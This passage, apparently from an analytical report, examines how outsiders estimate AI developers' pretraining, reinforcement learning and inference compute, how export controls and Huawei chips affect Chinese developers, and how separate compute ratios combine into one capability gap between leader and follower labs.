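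DeepSeek seems to be planning along these lines. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for inference rather than training. This is about a fifth of the 805,000 Ascend chips of all types that SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives for 2025. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that Huawei can't supply a site this large from existing stock. If Huawei does deliver, any Western chips that the Ascends replace in inference become available for training.

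*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of a Huawei system with 384 chips, points out that the same chips could also generate RL rollouts, and that RL may come to use as much chip time as pretraining. It also notes the system's high cost and power use, and doubts about its reliability in large training runs.

However, fast inference depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is what Huawei most lacks. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Nvidia will also get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the gap would be roughly 100-fold in compute but only 11-fold in memory capacity. The gap in memory bandwidth could be larger than 11-fold if Nvidia's memory is also faster. Still, Huawei's disadvantage should be much smaller in generating tokens than in pretraining.

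For now, foreign chips matter more than domestic ones. The IFP estimates in the ServerNews report put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% coming from US-designed chips. These totals include smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rented capacity would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, under conditions that include independent testing in the US.

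Ord expects export controls to work less well as inference becomes more important, because developers can spread inference over many smaller data centres and providers. A follower that can't assemble one large training cluster may still be able to rent enough scattered chips to serve its users. If it also generates rollouts on the rented chips, it can keep its best chips for pretraining and updating the model.

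## Can outsiders measure reinforcement learning and inference compute?

Outsiders can estimate pretraining compute fairly well for open models and roughly for closed ones. RL compute is much harder to estimate, because usually only the developer knows how many attempts the model made and how long they were. Inference compute is easier to estimate for a whole company than for one model. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of RL compute for any closed frontier model released that year.

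### How outsiders estimate pretraining

If a developer publishes a model's parameters and training tokens, the formula 6 × N × D gives its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind its database of AI models, prefers this kind of count where possible. Otherwise it uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

OpenAI said that it trained the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for about 2,500 days of V100 chip time. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the run took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak speed, so a wrong guess about utilisation causes only a small error.

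For closed models, the evidence is often just a remark about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used that figure to estimate the model's training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

A third method estimates a closed model's compute from its test scores. Researchers fit a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then use it to find the compute that matches the closed model's scores. Epoch AI advises against using these estimates to study how compute affects scores, since that would be circular.

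The database has three confidence levels, each meant as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31.

### Why these methods fail for RL

RL has no fixed body of text whose tokens an outsider could count. The model writes its own training text, and compute depends on how much it writes:

RL compute ≈ attempts × tokens per attempt × 8 × N

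Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion pretraining tokens, so pretraining took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If RL involved 80 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 5% of pretraining. With three times as many attempts, each three times as long, RL took 48%. An outsider with only the finished model would have little basis for choosing between these figures. The length of the model's answers isn't enough to tell them which is right, because attempts often get longer during training.

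The formula also leaves out reward models and failed runs, and it overcounts attempts that the developer generates but never trains on.

The hardware method works less well because utilisation varies more. Denain and Wu's assumptions for RL utilisation range from 1% to 20% of peak speed, so the same number of chip-hours could mean very different amounts of compute. Rollouts can also run on separate chips in other data centres.

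Test scores are a misleading guide to compute because RL raises them without using much more of it. Given the ninefold gain that Ho and Berg found for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a curve fitted to models without reasoning training would overestimate o1's compute by almost that much. Such a curve can also underestimate the compute of a large model with less efficient training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but didn't seem much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

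Epoch AI's estimate of the RL compute used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero was at least five times too high, even though DeepSeek had published the model and described the method. In a joint essay with Google DeepMind writers, Epoch AI put the RL compute at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. By DeepSeek's own figures, RL took less than 4% as many chip-hours as pretraining, and probably an even smaller share of the FLOP.

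### Grok 4 and GPT-5

xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart of compute for recent Grok models. As Ord reads it, Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. xAI also said that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

The chart may show chip time instead of FLOP. If so, and if the chips ran at 25% of peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 12.5% in RL, then RL took between a fifth and a half as many FLOP as pretraining.

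Epoch AI's estimates for the whole Grok 4 run don't settle the question. They are about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, the second extrapolated from Grok 3 using an assumed increase. If both are right, the chips averaged 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. That is high even for pretraining, and implausible if half the chip time went to RL. Either xAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

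The evidence on GPT-5 is more indirect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

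OpenAI could instead have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or done enough RL on a smaller model to match GPT-4.5's total training compute. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time than OpenAI had, given the competition from Anthropic and others. It concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could, and that GPT-5 still used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

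This is a plausible account of OpenAI's constraints, but it doesn't measure RL compute. Later evidence supports the part about pretraining. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model. OpenAI has since published its models' pretraining losses (a lower loss means better prediction of text). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, while GPT-4.5's was about level with that of the much later GPT-5.5.

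Loss also depends on data and training methods, and GPT-4 split text into tokens differently from later models, which may distort that comparison. Still, GPT-5 very probably used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Its total training compute would have exceeded GPT-4.5's only if OpenAI had used far more for RL than Epoch AI thinks was practical.

### What developers revealed in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his statement, doesn't specify whether the figure includes RL. Even if it does, the figure is only an upper limit on those models' total training compute and doesn't show how much of it went to RL.

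Cursor, which makes coding software, reportedly used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. The source is a vendor's blog post, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), which also claims that post-training now takes more compute than pretraining at frontier labs. Composer 1.5 is weak evidence for that broader claim because Cursor specialises in one kind of task.

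The public figures on RL shares are therefore few and of uneven quality:

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | Probably under 10% | Guess by Epoch AI |
| R1-Zero | Under 4% in chip-hours | DeepSeek |
| Grok 4 | About 100%, possibly in chip time | xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Digital Applied |
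| Claude models of 2026 | Unknown | None |

Outsiders can't make up for the missing data by extrapolating. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would have risen from 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024 to 100% in May 2025 and 10,000% in January 2026. Epoch AI expected such growth to last little more than a year.

### The final run and the research budget

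A developer's research spending is often easier to find than the compute used for any one of its models. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, based on reporting by The Information. The 2024 figure includes $3 billion for training models. Epoch AI derived the other $2 billion from a $1 billion charge for "research compute amortization", which spreads the cost of equipment over the years it is used. It assumed the equipment lasts two years, so it doubled the charge. If the equipment lasts four years, the total would be $7 billion.

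Only about $500 million of the 2024 total went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders instead of running their own experiments. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this expectation, but the Chinese developer Z.ai spent only 12.3% of its $216 million on final runs, close to OpenAI's 9.6%.

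The picture is similar for Anthropic in 2026. Its filing for a stock market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, at least $5.93 billion of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million, so $5.93 billion would pay for about 30 of them. Outsiders can't tell how much of that money went to RL.

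It is also less clear in RL what counts as part of the final run. For DeepSeek's R1, including R1-Zero and data generation multiplies the post-training chip-hours by 3.6.

### Signs of inference compute

Customers can often see how many tokens a model uses for a task. Converting tokens into FLOP requires the number of active parameters, which developers of closed models rarely publish. If that number is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is the compute per task. A developer might also run several attempts and return only one.

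Prices and revenue are worse guides, because profit margins change. Tom's Hardware gives these figures for Anthropic:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Share of compute spending used for serving, at most | 44% | 27% |

In the first half of 2025, serving cost Anthropic 88 cents per dollar of revenue. An outsider who applied that rate a year later would have estimated serving costs at $14.3 billion, six times the actual figure. Much of the fall in the rate came from a surge in demand for compute that Anthropic had bought in advance.

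Power capacity is a better guide to the size of a whole fleet. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Computing capacity grew about 17-fold while power grew about 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. To estimate computing capacity from power, an outsider therefore also needs to know which kinds of chips the fleet uses.

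A lab's chip fleet is harder to estimate when the lab is part of a larger company. Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and other products, so Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's fleet at the end of 2025 is wide, from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

None of these figures shows what the chips were doing. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads and doesn't explain how the company divides the cost. Some inference is also used for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher's use of AI in October 2026 was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Outsiders can't distinguish this work from customer requests or RL rollouts by looking at data centre power.

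### What a tenfold error does to the total

An error in RL compute matters more when RL makes up more of the total. Suppose that an outsider estimates pretraining correctly but gets RL wrong by a factor of ten:

| RL's share of the estimated total | True total if RL was ten times the estimate | True total if RL was a tenth of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.45 times the estimate | 0.96 times |
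| 50% | 5.5 times | 0.55 times |
| 80% | 8.2 times | 0.28 times |

A tenfold underestimate of RL compute would be tolerable for most purposes if RL's estimated share of the total was 5%. If the estimated share was 50%, the same error would put the total well outside the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its most confident figures. A low estimated share is still reassuring only if the estimate is good, because with a tenfold error, RL's true share would be about a third rather than 5%.

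An error in estimating RL compute probably leads to a smaller error in estimating capability. On Ord's slopes, multiplying RL compute by ten improves capability about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 2.2. Someone comparing developers' abilities can therefore tolerate a larger error in RL compute than someone checking compliance with a legal limit on FLOP.

### Training-compute thresholds

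Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If outsiders estimate a model's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of it RL, but the RL compute was ten times their estimate, the true total is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the Act's threshold.

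The joint essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers argues that even an exact count of compute would measure capability poorly. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute, so a single total worked reasonably well. Now a small amount of reasoning training can improve a model far more than the same compute used for further pretraining, and tools and longer reasoning add capability after training ends.

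The usual totals also leave out the compute used to train and run reward models. Compute used to generate synthetic data counts under the EU law but didn't count under the Biden administration's executive order, which is no longer in force. Even the EU's approach may miss some of this compute, such as that used to run the models that created whole training environments for Moonshot's Kimi K2.

The essay doesn't call for abandoning compute thresholds, which it presents as a way to pick out models for closer examination, alongside capability tests and rules for particular uses or whole organisations. Developers allocate compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and it is comparable between companies.

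A separate limit on post-training would need even better measurements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³, according to Ruiloba Portilla. DeepSeek's published 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 come to between 2.6 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 5% to 20% of their peak 16-bit speed. An inspector couldn't be sure from the GPU-hours alone whether R1 exceeded the post-training limit.

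OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as the basis for a common limit on frontier models. Kaplan objects that RL can greatly improve a model without changing this loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores only 137, so a limit on loss would restrict it before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers to rely more on RL.

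### What developers could report

A few numbers would remove most of the uncertainty about RL compute. If a developer reported the active parameters of its model, the tokens generated in RL and the tokens used for updates, outsiders could calculate the main part directly. A fuller report would add:

- compute for reward models, teacher models and synthetic data
- chip-hours for each stage, with chip types and utilisation
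- compute used for abandoned runs and other experiments
- the division of inference between customers, internal use and RL

Companies face legal consequences for false figures in stock market filings, but the filings give only company totals, which don't separate RL from pretraining.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep the rest secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer view of its position. Confidential reports to a regulator, or auditors working inside the company, would avoid much of this problem. OpenAI also wants labs to be required to publish indicators of how much AI speeds up their research. Its own report focuses on coding agents and doesn't break down compute.

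### Do open developers look closer or further behind?

An open developer that publishes the cost of its training runs can look further behind in compute than it is if outsiders compare that cost with a competitor's total R&D compute spending. The published runs for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 cost about $5.9 million. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 850 times that on R&D compute, but only about 85 times that on final runs. Using the larger ratio also makes DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

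Hidden RL has the opposite effect. Suppose a closed leader used 50 units of compute each for pretraining and RL, while an open follower used 10 for pretraining and 5 for RL. The true compute ratio is 6.7:1, but an outsider who misses the leader's RL would calculate 3.3:1. The outsider would then attribute too much of the leader's performance to better methods and too little to compute.

Capability comparisons avoid this problem. Epoch AI's June 2026 newsletter put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. But that comparison covers only released models, and OpenAI's loss chart includes an unreleased model with a clear lead over GPT-6.2. Open developers are therefore probably further behind the leaders' best internal models than public test scores suggest.

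## How do separate compute ratios combine into one gap?

With exchange rates, gaps in pretraining, RL and inference compute can be converted into orders of magnitude (OOM) of pretraining and added up. For example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute and the same split between pretraining and RL is 1.33 OOM behind. To catch up by expanding only pretraining, it would need about 22 times as much pretraining compute. Copying the leader's outputs and using more inference compute per answer could reduce this to about 6 times. These totals are rough, because the exchange rates are uncertain and the method assumes that each kind of compute can always replace the others.

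### The formula

With logarithms to base 10, the gap is

gap = log(pretraining ratio) + log(RL ratio)/3 + log(inference ratio)/1.5

Each ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and the gap is measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) of pretraining compute. The inference ratio compares compute per task, so the size of the fleet doesn't affect it.

The divisors, 3 for RL and 1.5 for inference, come from Ord's estimate that 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of pretraining are equivalent to 6 OOM of RL or 3 OOM of inference. A tenfold lead in RL compute therefore counts as 0.33 OOM of pretraining, or a factor of 2.2. A tenfold lead in inference compute per task counts as 0.67 OOM, or a factor of 4.6.

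Ord got the RL divisor by doubling the inference divisor, so if the true inference divisor is 1 instead of 1.5, the RL divisor falls from 3 to 2.

### A follower with a tenth of the compute

Suppose that the leader spends 70 units of compute on pretraining and 30 on RL, while the follower has 10 units for both. The follower's position depends on what it does with them:

| Follower's choices | Pretraining term | RL term | Inference term | Gap in OOM | As a pretraining ratio |
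| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same split as the leader (7 and 3) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 22:1 |
| 9.5 on pretraining, 0.5 on RL | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0 | 1.46 | 29:1 |
| 9.5 and 0.5, with distillation | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0 | 1.13 | 13:1 |
| 9.5 and 0.5, with distillation and longer thinking | 0.87 | 0.26 | −0.32 | 0.81 | 6:1 |

Moving compute from RL to pretraining makes the follower slightly worse off, because the RL ratio rises to 60:1. Distillation more than makes up for this if it makes each unit of the follower's RL compute count as ten, as in the table. That figure is at the low end of the range DeepSeek's results suggest. In the last row, the follower's model also uses three times as many tokens per task as the leader's.

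That row assumes that both models use the same compute per token. If both developers trained at the Chinchilla ratio, the follower's model would have only about 37% of the leader's parameters, so three times the leader's tokens would take 1.1 times the leader's compute. To use three times the leader's compute, the follower would need about eight times the leader's tokens.

### Why the result isn't a chip ratio

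A tenfold lead in all three kinds of compute gives a gap of 1 + 0.33 + 0.67, or 2 OOM. The follower could close this gap by increasing each kind of compute tenfold. It would need a hundredfold increase only if it expanded pretraining alone.

To turn a gap back into a compute ratio, we can ask how far the leader could cut its training budget before it only matched the follower. Suppose it keeps its 70/30 split and its tokens per task. Each tenfold cut then narrows the gap by 1.33 OOM, so the cut that closes the gap, in OOM, is the gap divided by 1.33. For the four rows, this gives ratios of 10:1, 12:1, 7:1 and 4:1, which we call same-split ratios below.

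The follower in the last row therefore performs as well as a scaled-down copy of the leader with a quarter of the leader's training compute, although the follower has only a tenth of the leader's compute. To match the leader, it would need four times its current training compute, or about 38 units of pretraining and 2 of RL.

### Which input moves the answer most?

The next table starts from the last row, where the gap is 6:1, and changes one input at a time:

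| Input | Range | Gap as a pretraining ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's pretraining compute | A third to three times the estimate | 2:1 to 19:1 |
| Leader's RL compute | A tenth to ten times the estimate | 3:1 to 14:1 |
| Value of distillation | From making up the whole RL deficit to nothing | 4:1 to 14:1 |
| Follower's tokens per task | Ten times the leader's to the same number | 3:1 to 13:1 |
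| OOM of RL worth one of pretraining | 4 to 1.5 | 6:1 to 12:1 |
| OOM of inference worth one of pretraining | 1 to 2 | 4:1 to 8:1 |

Pretraining compute has the largest effect on the combined gap. An error of a factor of three in either direction, the margin Epoch AI allows for its most confident estimates, changes the gap more than a tenfold error in RL compute does. The pretraining figure is therefore the one to check first, even though the RL figure is usually much less certain.

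Hidden RL matters even less if outsiders know the leader's total training compute but not how it was split between pretraining and RL. With a total of 100 units, the gap stays between 5.5:1 and 6.5:1 for any RL share from 10% to 50%, because more RL would mean less pretraining. Errors are larger when outsiders know the pretraining compute and have to guess how much RL was added.

An exchange rate matters more when it applies to a larger ratio. In the last row, distillation has reduced the RL ratio to 6:1, so the RL rate has a modest effect. In the second row, the RL ratio is 60:1, and the gap grows from 29:1 to 113:1 if better methods have doubled the slope of RL, as Epoch AI thinks possible. The follower could then reduce the gap to 45:1 by spending 6 units on pretraining and 4 on RL.

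The rates for RL and inference are linked, so an error in one can also cancel an error in the other. If the RL rate is always twice the inference rate, the gap in the last row stays between 6:1 and 7:1 for any inference rate from 1 to 2, because the follower's deficit in RL nearly offsets its lead in tokens per task.

### How freely can one input replace another?

Adding logarithms is the same as taking a weighted geometric mean of the follower's shortfalls. In the second row, the leader has 7.4 times as much pretraining compute as the follower and 60 times as much RL compute. Pretraining has three times the weight of RL, so the mean is 7.4^¾ × 60^¼, or 12.4, the same-split ratio.

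Other ways of averaging make it harder to compensate for a shortage. A weighted arithmetic mean of the same two shortfalls is 20.5. If the scarcest input sets the limit, the result is the larger shortfall, 60. Economists use a family of formulas called constant elasticity of substitution (CES) that includes all three cases, in which one parameter sets how easily the inputs replace each other.

Villalobos and Atkinson considered constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formulas for training and inference compute and found that no single form fitted every technique. CES can describe changes in model size when performance is far from perfect. They suggest a logarithmic version when performance is close to perfect, because the range over which training and inference compute can replace each other shrinks. They suggest a hyperbola for writing programs with unlimited attempts, where more attempts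 kept helping.

In experiments with the board game Hex, a player's strength was a constant plus one S-curve for training compute and another for search. The contributions added up, as in the formula above, but neither was a straight line.

The straight-line assumption fails most clearly for large ratios. If a developer gave a model 100,000 times its usual inference compute, the formula would count this as 3.3 OOM of pretraining, or a factor of about 2,200. In an essay for Forethought, Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of most of that compute, since getting past the plateau would take much more research. For ordinary language tasks, where extra inference replaces only about 1 OOM of training compute, the inference term should stop at about 1 OOM.

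### If weak pretraining also weakens RL

The formula gives a tenfold increase in RL compute the same value for every developer, but in the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models with more pretraining gained more from RL.

We can include this by calculating each developer's gain from RL separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RL starts to help at 0.001 units of compute. For the leader, each OOM of RL compute after that is worth a third of an OOM of pretraining. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's pretraining compute, it is worth only a quarter of an OOM.

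The leader's 30 units of RL are 4.5 OOM above the starting point and add the equivalent of 1.49 OOM of pretraining. The second-row follower's 0.5 units are 2.7 OOM above the starting point and, at a slope of 0.26, add the equivalent of 0.70 OOM. The RL term is the difference between these two amounts, which is now 0.79 OOM instead of 0.59, so the total gap grows from 29:1 to 45:1.

These ratios now describe pretraining for a model without RL, where extra pretraining has only its direct effect. The follower does use RL, and extra pretraining would also make that RL more effective, so it would need only about 22 times as much pretraining to catch up.

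The same-split ratio hardly changes. A follower that uses the leader's split is still equivalent to a leader with a tenth of the budget, because that leader would have the same weak base model. In the second row, the ratio falls from 12:1 to 10.5:1 because pretraining is worth more than in the simple formula, and this follower put nearly all its compute into pretraining.

### If RL reaches a ceiling

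With a fixed set of tasks, RL eventually stops helping. On the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, the gain from a small percentage increase in compute is proportional to the fraction of the possible gain already made times the fraction that remains. Their longest run had made 98% of its possible gain by the end. At that point, the same percentage increase in compute adds only a thirteenth as much as it did at 50%.

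To apply this to the case, suppose that the curve is as steep as in that run, the halfway point is 1 unit of RL and the whole gain from RL is worth 1 OOM of pretraining:

| RL compute, in effective units | Developer | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Leader | 99.7% |
| 5 | Follower with distillation | 94% |
| 3 | Follower with the leader's split | 87% |
| 0.5 | Follower that spends little on RL | 24% |

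The leader's tenfold advantage over a follower with 3 units is now worth 0.13 orders of magnitude, so the total gap falls from 22:1 to 14:1. For the follower with 0.5 units, the gap grows from 29:1 to 43:1 because it misses the gains from the steep part of the curve. Distillation helps this follower especially, cutting the gap to 8:1.

The result depends heavily on where the curve is steep. If the halfway point were 10 units instead of 1, even the follower with distillation would be behind by 31:1. Early results from a run may not show where the halfway point is. Cheng and colleagues note that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at more compute than most developers can afford.

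The ceiling may also depend on the base model. In the chess experiments, only the 20-million-parameter models came close to levelling off during RL, so the researchers could estimate ceilings only for them. Across ten runs, the estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings. If this holds for larger models, a follower with a weaker base model would level off at a lower score, and more RL on the same tasks would not close the gap.

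### Where the models disagree

The table compares the same-split ratios from the four versions of the formula:

| Version | Same split as leader | 9.5 and 0.5 | With distillation | With longer thinking too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 10:1 | 12:1 | 7.0:1 | 4.0:1 |
| RL slope depends on pretraining | 10:1 | 10.5:1 | 7.1:1 | 4.5:1 |
| RL has a ceiling | 10:1 | 20:1 | 7.1:1 | 3.8:1 |
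| Scarcest input sets the limit | 10:1 | 60:1 | 7.4:1 | 7.4:1 |

The first column is 10:1 by definition, because a follower with the same split as the leader is behind by the same ratio in every type of compute. The versions also give nearly the same gap for the follower with distillation, which is about equally far behind in pretraining (7.4:1) and RL (6:1).

The four versions differ most on the follower that neglects RL, whose gap ranges from 10.5:1 to 60:1 depending on whether strong pretraining can make up for the lack of RL. The last column shows a similar difference for inference. Longer thinking helps a good deal in three versions and not at all in the fourth.

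Which version fits best depends on the task. The additive version is a reasonable first guess for reasoning problems that both models solve some of the time. The version with a ceiling fits better when both developers train on the same limited set of tasks. Pretraining sets the limit on tasks that depend on obscure facts.

### Each test gives a different gap

All the rates come from particular tests, mostly in mathematics and games. Epoch AI found that the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking budget was four times as high on Mock AIME, a mathematics test, as on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The CEG can also differ between two mathematics tests. OpenAI's reasoning models had a larger CEG on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while the reverse was true for Claude.

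On a test of facts where neither RL nor longer thinking helps, the gap depends only on pretraining compute. The follower that puts 9.5 units into pretraining is 7.4:1 behind, with or without distillation. If it had copied the leader's split, it would have been 10:1 behind. The best split for mathematics can therefore be worse for knowledge.

The difficulty of a test also affects the rates. On the easiest chess puzzles, the larger models soon solved nearly everything, so their RL slopes looked small. The same models continued to improve on harder puzzles, so an analyst who used only the easiest ones would wrongly conclude that RL compute is worth little to a strong model.

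Roberts and colleagues point out that calculating the benefit of repeated attempts from an average success rate overstates it. Suppose that a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and never solves another. Using its average success rate of 25%, we would expect four attempts to solve 68% of problems. The correct figure is 47%, because extra attempts don't help with the second problem. Roberts and colleagues avoid this error by modelling how success rates vary between problems. The formula above doesn't, so it may overstate how much a follower gains from extra attempts.

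### Published attempts at a combined measure

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose the closest published equivalent:

combined compute = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They call it a straightforward but imperfect measure and leave the weights a and b open. It has no separate term for RL.

Their theory of reasoning helps explain when such a sum should work. The theory models a task as a series of m skills. At each step, the model finds and correctly applies the next skill with probability q, so the task takes m/q steps on average. With 25 tokens per step, a task with five skills takes 625 tokens if q is 0.2. If better training doubles q, the model needs half as many tokens, so training replaces inference at a steady rate. If the model lacks one of the skills, q is zero for that step and no number of tokens is enough.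 The theory resembles the additive formula when the model has all the skills a task requires, and the scarcest-input version when it lacks one.

Other published formulas cover different parts of the problem:

| Source | Inputs | How they combine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ellis-Mohr and colleagues | Training and inference | Weighted sum of logarithms |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, for Hex | Training and search | Sum of two S-curves |
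| Roberts and colleagues | Model size, training text and number of attempts | Sum of separate losses |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | Pretraining and RL | RL slope depends on pretraining |
| Ord | Pretraining, RL and inference | Exchange rates, without a total |

Only Ord covers all three kinds of compute, and he presents his comparison with pretraining as an educated guess. Nobody appears to have tested a formula that combines all three on models that use different amounts of each. Such a test would need many training runs, with each trained model evaluated at several token budgets.

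Ellis-Mohr and colleagues intend their measure partly for regulators. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that current compute rules, such as the EU AI Act's threshold, count only training compute. Ord's essay for Forethought warns that adding inference to a threshold would cause serious problems, because the threshold is meant to separate models that could be dangerous from those that can't be. Inference compute can change with every use, so the same model could be below the limit for one task and above it for another. He suggests a rule might instead cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and some models above a smaller threshold.

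A comparison between two developers has less trouble with this, as long as it states how many tokens each model uses per task.

### Adding better methods

The formula so far assumes that both developers have equally good methods, apart from distillation. To use effective compute instead of physical compute, an analyst has to apply each efficiency multiplier to the kind of compute that it saves:

| Follower's advantage | Where it enters | Reduction in the gap |
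| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining is twice as efficient | Pretraining ratio | 0.30 OOM |
| RL is twice as efficient | RL ratio | 0.10 OOM |
| Each answer needs half the inference compute | Inference ratio | 0.20 OOM |
| A technique has a CEG of 2 | Added directly to the total | 0.30 OOM |

The last row needs no exchange rate because a CEG is already expressed in training compute. Multiplying the follower's whole budget by two in every row would overstate the benefit of better RL or inference methods.

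Differences in methods could outweigh everything else in the calculation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If the follower's methods were six months behind the leader's, this would add 0.24 to 0.89 OOM to the gap. The gap in the last row of the original case would grow from 6:1 to between 11:1 and 50:1. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a narrower range, a factor of 2 to 6 a year, which would put the gap between 9:1 and 16:1.

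### Counting the same gain twice

Some efficiency estimates already include gains that the formula adds separately. Suppose a leader has a reasoning model with a CEG of 10 that writes 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary model. The CEG adds 1 OOM to the leader's advantage, and the inference term adds another 0.98 OOM, for a combined advantage of nearly 100:1. That total is too high, because the measured gain was only tenfold and already included the effect of longer thinking.

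Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the CEG to training and half to longer thinking. An analyst who keeps a separate inference term should therefore add only the training half, or 0.5 OOM. That half comes largely from RL, so the analyst also has to drop the separate RL term. It is safer to use either the total CEG or the separate terms, but not both.

Yearly rates of progress can also cause double counting. If an estimate of 60 times a year includes the arrival of reasoning models, adding it to the RL and inference terms counts part of that progress twice.

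The original case may also contain this kind of overlap. Training on a leader's long solutions teaches a model to write long solutions itself, so some of the measured benefit of distillation probably comes from longer answers. If that measured benefit already includes the effect of the extra tokens in the last row, those tokens shouldn't reduce the gap again, and the follower is still 13:1 behind instead of 6:1.
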